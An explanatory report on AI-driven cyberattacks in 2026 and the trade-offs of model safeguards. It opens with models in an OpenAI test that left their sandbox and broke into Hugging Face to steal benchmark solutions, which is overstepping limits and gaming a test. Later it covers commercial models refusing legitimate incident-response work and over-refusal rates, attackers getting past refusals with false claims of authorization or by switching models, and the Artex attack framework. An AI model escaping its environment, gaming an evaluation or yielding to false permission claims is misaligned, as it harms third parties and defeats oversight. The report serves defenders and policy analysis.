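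The most advanced attack of summer 2026 arose during an OpenAI test and involved no criminals. In July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could exploit software flaws. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI used versions that refused fewer requests and left off the classifiers that screen its public service.

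OpenAI (2026) explained that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but the models found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, might have the benchmark's solutions, then broke into the company's systems and took solutions from its production database. As far as OpenAI could tell, the models were only trying to do well on the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents running on an unknown model. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI recognised its connection to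 the attack only on 20 July, after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The incident is good evidence of what leading models can do without many of the safeguards that a jailbreak would have to defeat. According to OpenAI, the models found and used previously unknown flaws in real systems whose source code they couldn't read. The incident is poor evidence about jailbreaks, however, because OpenAI had removed those safeguards itself.

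### The refusals that responders met

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted to use language models to work out what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

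The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

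Cisco Talos later called this kind of obstruction a "safety penalty", meaning the time that security staff lose when safeguards for the general public block their work. Talos says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay, and the whole analysis took only hours, so any delay was probably short. But Hugging Face could switch models more easily than most organizations, because running open-weight models is its business.

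A classifier that blocks only one ordinary request in two thousand may still block most of what a company's responders send during a break-in, because those requests consist largely of attack material. Refusals can be most frequent for the tasks that matter most in an emergency. In the students' competition, the three models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system, but none of those about reading logs.

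Talos suggests several ways to prepare. A company can buy its own hardware and run an open-weight model on it, but this is expensive and requires staff with the skills to do it. It can rent capacity from a service that runs the customer's chosen model without adding filters, though that capacity is often scarce. It can also keep its commercial model and use software to pass any refused request to a smaller model the company controls. Talos's most speculative idea is for companies in one industry to share a model, but they would have to agree on rules for it, and all of them might need it on the same day.

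Larkfield has one IT manager, so it could reasonably rent but not build. It could also apply to one of the providers' programmes for verified defenders before an incident. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the intrusion, when the commercial models had already refused its requests. Willison considers the episode the strongest evidence so far that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

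### The autumn attacks

Attackers began to use agents much more widely after the summer. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the agency attributed the rise to attackers who had taken agent frameworks written for authorised testing and connected them to cheap open models, or to commercial models through illegal resellers.

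The agency identified Artex, released as free software in July, as the framework attracting the most attention. The FBI said in an alert of 13 November, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that attackers had used Artex since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and many other targets. Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information on about 67,000 people. After a compromise affecting customers of the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected organisations.

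Artex's developer took the original down in October, but by then people had copied and modified the code, and a commercial version was on sale. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet, which suggests that many of its users are as careless as the people in Talos's sample.

The European Commission confirmed on 19 November that it had detected what its spokesman called an "AI-generated cyber campaign" on 22 October. According to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), Politico identified the tool as Artex, citing the EU's own computer emergency team, but the Commission did not name a tool. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so the attackers may not have directly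 caused all of that disruption. The Commission notified the people affected but found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly.

The FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The warning covers campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. It describes Artex as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks. It also advises defenders to look for network traffic labelled with friendly words such as "authorized", so some attackers seem to make unverified claims of authorization to their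 targets' computers as well as to their models.

The FBI didn't name the targeted agencies or say how many attacks there had been. Skinner adds that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but gives no number. Several US agencies also had outages that autumn, but officials blamed technical faults for most of them.

### Observed attacks and forecasts

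The NCSC stated that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked, but it also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". The agency seems to mean that agents do familiar things faster, more thoroughly, at lower cost and without tiring. This isn't a capability gain by the narrow definition, but it matters considerably to a company that relied on nobody bothering to try every possible way in.

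Some of the reported rise may come from better detection. Agent frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, and companies knew what to look for once agencies had published the signs of Artex. But better detection is unlikely to explain the whole rise, given the separate reports from Britain, Brussels and Washington.

The autumn attacks bear out some official forecasts better than others.

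| Forecast | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI tools will almost certainly increase attacks on systems that lack security fixes by 2027 (NCSC) | The attacks the NCSC describes used familiar weaknesses |
| The most significant development will probably be AI that helps find and exploit flaws (NCSC) | OpenAI's models did this at Hugging Face, but the NCSC saw no novel weaknesses in the autumn attacks |
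| AI will transform both attack and defence within months (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, in June) | Attacks rose within months, but the NCSC's David Chismon considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on |
| Future attack frameworks may be quieter (NCSC) | The current ones are still easy to detect |

The forecasts about flaws come from an earlier NCSC assessment. Chismon also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Cisco Talos goes further, writing that after the Hugging Face intrusion the only thing missing is malicious intent, which attackers will supply in time. That may be right, but an attacker would also need a comparable model to repeat the intrusion. OpenAI's models had OpenAI's computing resources and included a prototype that no criminal could use.

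### How far behind are the open models?

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability. If that held for Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. The US government had Fable 5 withdrawn, but nobody could withdraw an open-weight model after its release, and users could remove any classifier added to it.

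An estimate like this covers only when an open model can match a closed one in tests. Criminals could take longer to get the machines and software to use it well. However, a service that rents out open models removes much of that difficulty, and frameworks like Artex provide the software for free.

Cisco Talos argues that attackers no longer need jailbreaks because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. It says that state-sponsored groups did this after providers banned them, but it names no cases. Its own logs only partly support this argument, since they come mainly from commercial tools, which many of the attackers kept using despite the safeguards. They probably valued the stronger models or the convenience, and falsely claiming permission took almost no effort.

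A commercial model refused one Spanish-speaking operator's requests to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The operator spent a lot of time trying to persuade it, then switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work quickly. The agent then copied one app's database, which contained more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

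### What the safeguards still achieve

The refusal only delayed the Telegram operator. Safeguards on closed models are more useful where no open model can do the job yet. Refusing to write a mailing platform or a simple flooding tool achieves little, because many models can write one. But a delay of four to seven months in criminals' ability to find new flaws in widely used software could let defenders find and repair those flaws first. The delay helps only if defenders have access to the stronger model during that time and companies install the repairs.

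Safeguards also make attacks harder and more expensive. The novice with the televisions got stuck, and users of illegal resellers have to pay for access that may disappear. Finding a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models can also be expensive, as FAR.AI's tests showed. But the false claims in Talos's logs took only a sentence or two. Strong classifiers on one kind of request do little to make an attack harder if the attacker can get most of the help they need through ordinary conversation.

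The best argument for closed models may be that a provider can watch how people use them and close accounts, as Anthropic did in the 2025 espionage case. But monitoring failed to stop many of the people in Talos's logs, or at least to stop them soon enough. Stolen business accounts make misuse harder to detect and stop, because the user appears to be a legitimate customer and a ban cuts off the victim.

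Claims of permission would matter less if models gave them no weight in either direction and providers checked permission outside the conversation. The verified-access programmes check the customer's identity this way, but they can't fully establish that the customer owns the server it asks the model to attack. A provider could require proof of control over a target before allowing the riskiest work, much as website owners prove control of a domain when they apply for a security certificate. That would slow some honest testers and have no effect on open-weight models.

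### Basic security first

The NCSC says good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Such practice works whichever model the attacker uses and however they obtained it, and it doesn't hinder responders.

The logs support the agency's assessment. One operator had a list of 814 installations of a download program that they could log in to, most of which still had the default password. Talos found no direct proof that AI had built this operator's tools. Attackers stole keys and passwords from 54 targets through a flaw that researchers had already made public. According to the NCSC, an agent can find a forgotten key in minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Paradox.ai's forgotten test account went unnoticed for about six years, but would be unlikely to last as long now.

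Basic security can't repair a flaw that nobody knows about, and the intruder at Hugging Face used such flaws. A company can still limit how far an intruder gets and how long the intrusion goes unnoticed. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on what may run on its systems. The intruder had moved through its networks over a weekend, so the company also changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day. At Larkfield, a three-hour attack on a Friday night would end long before the IT manager read the alerts on Monday morning.
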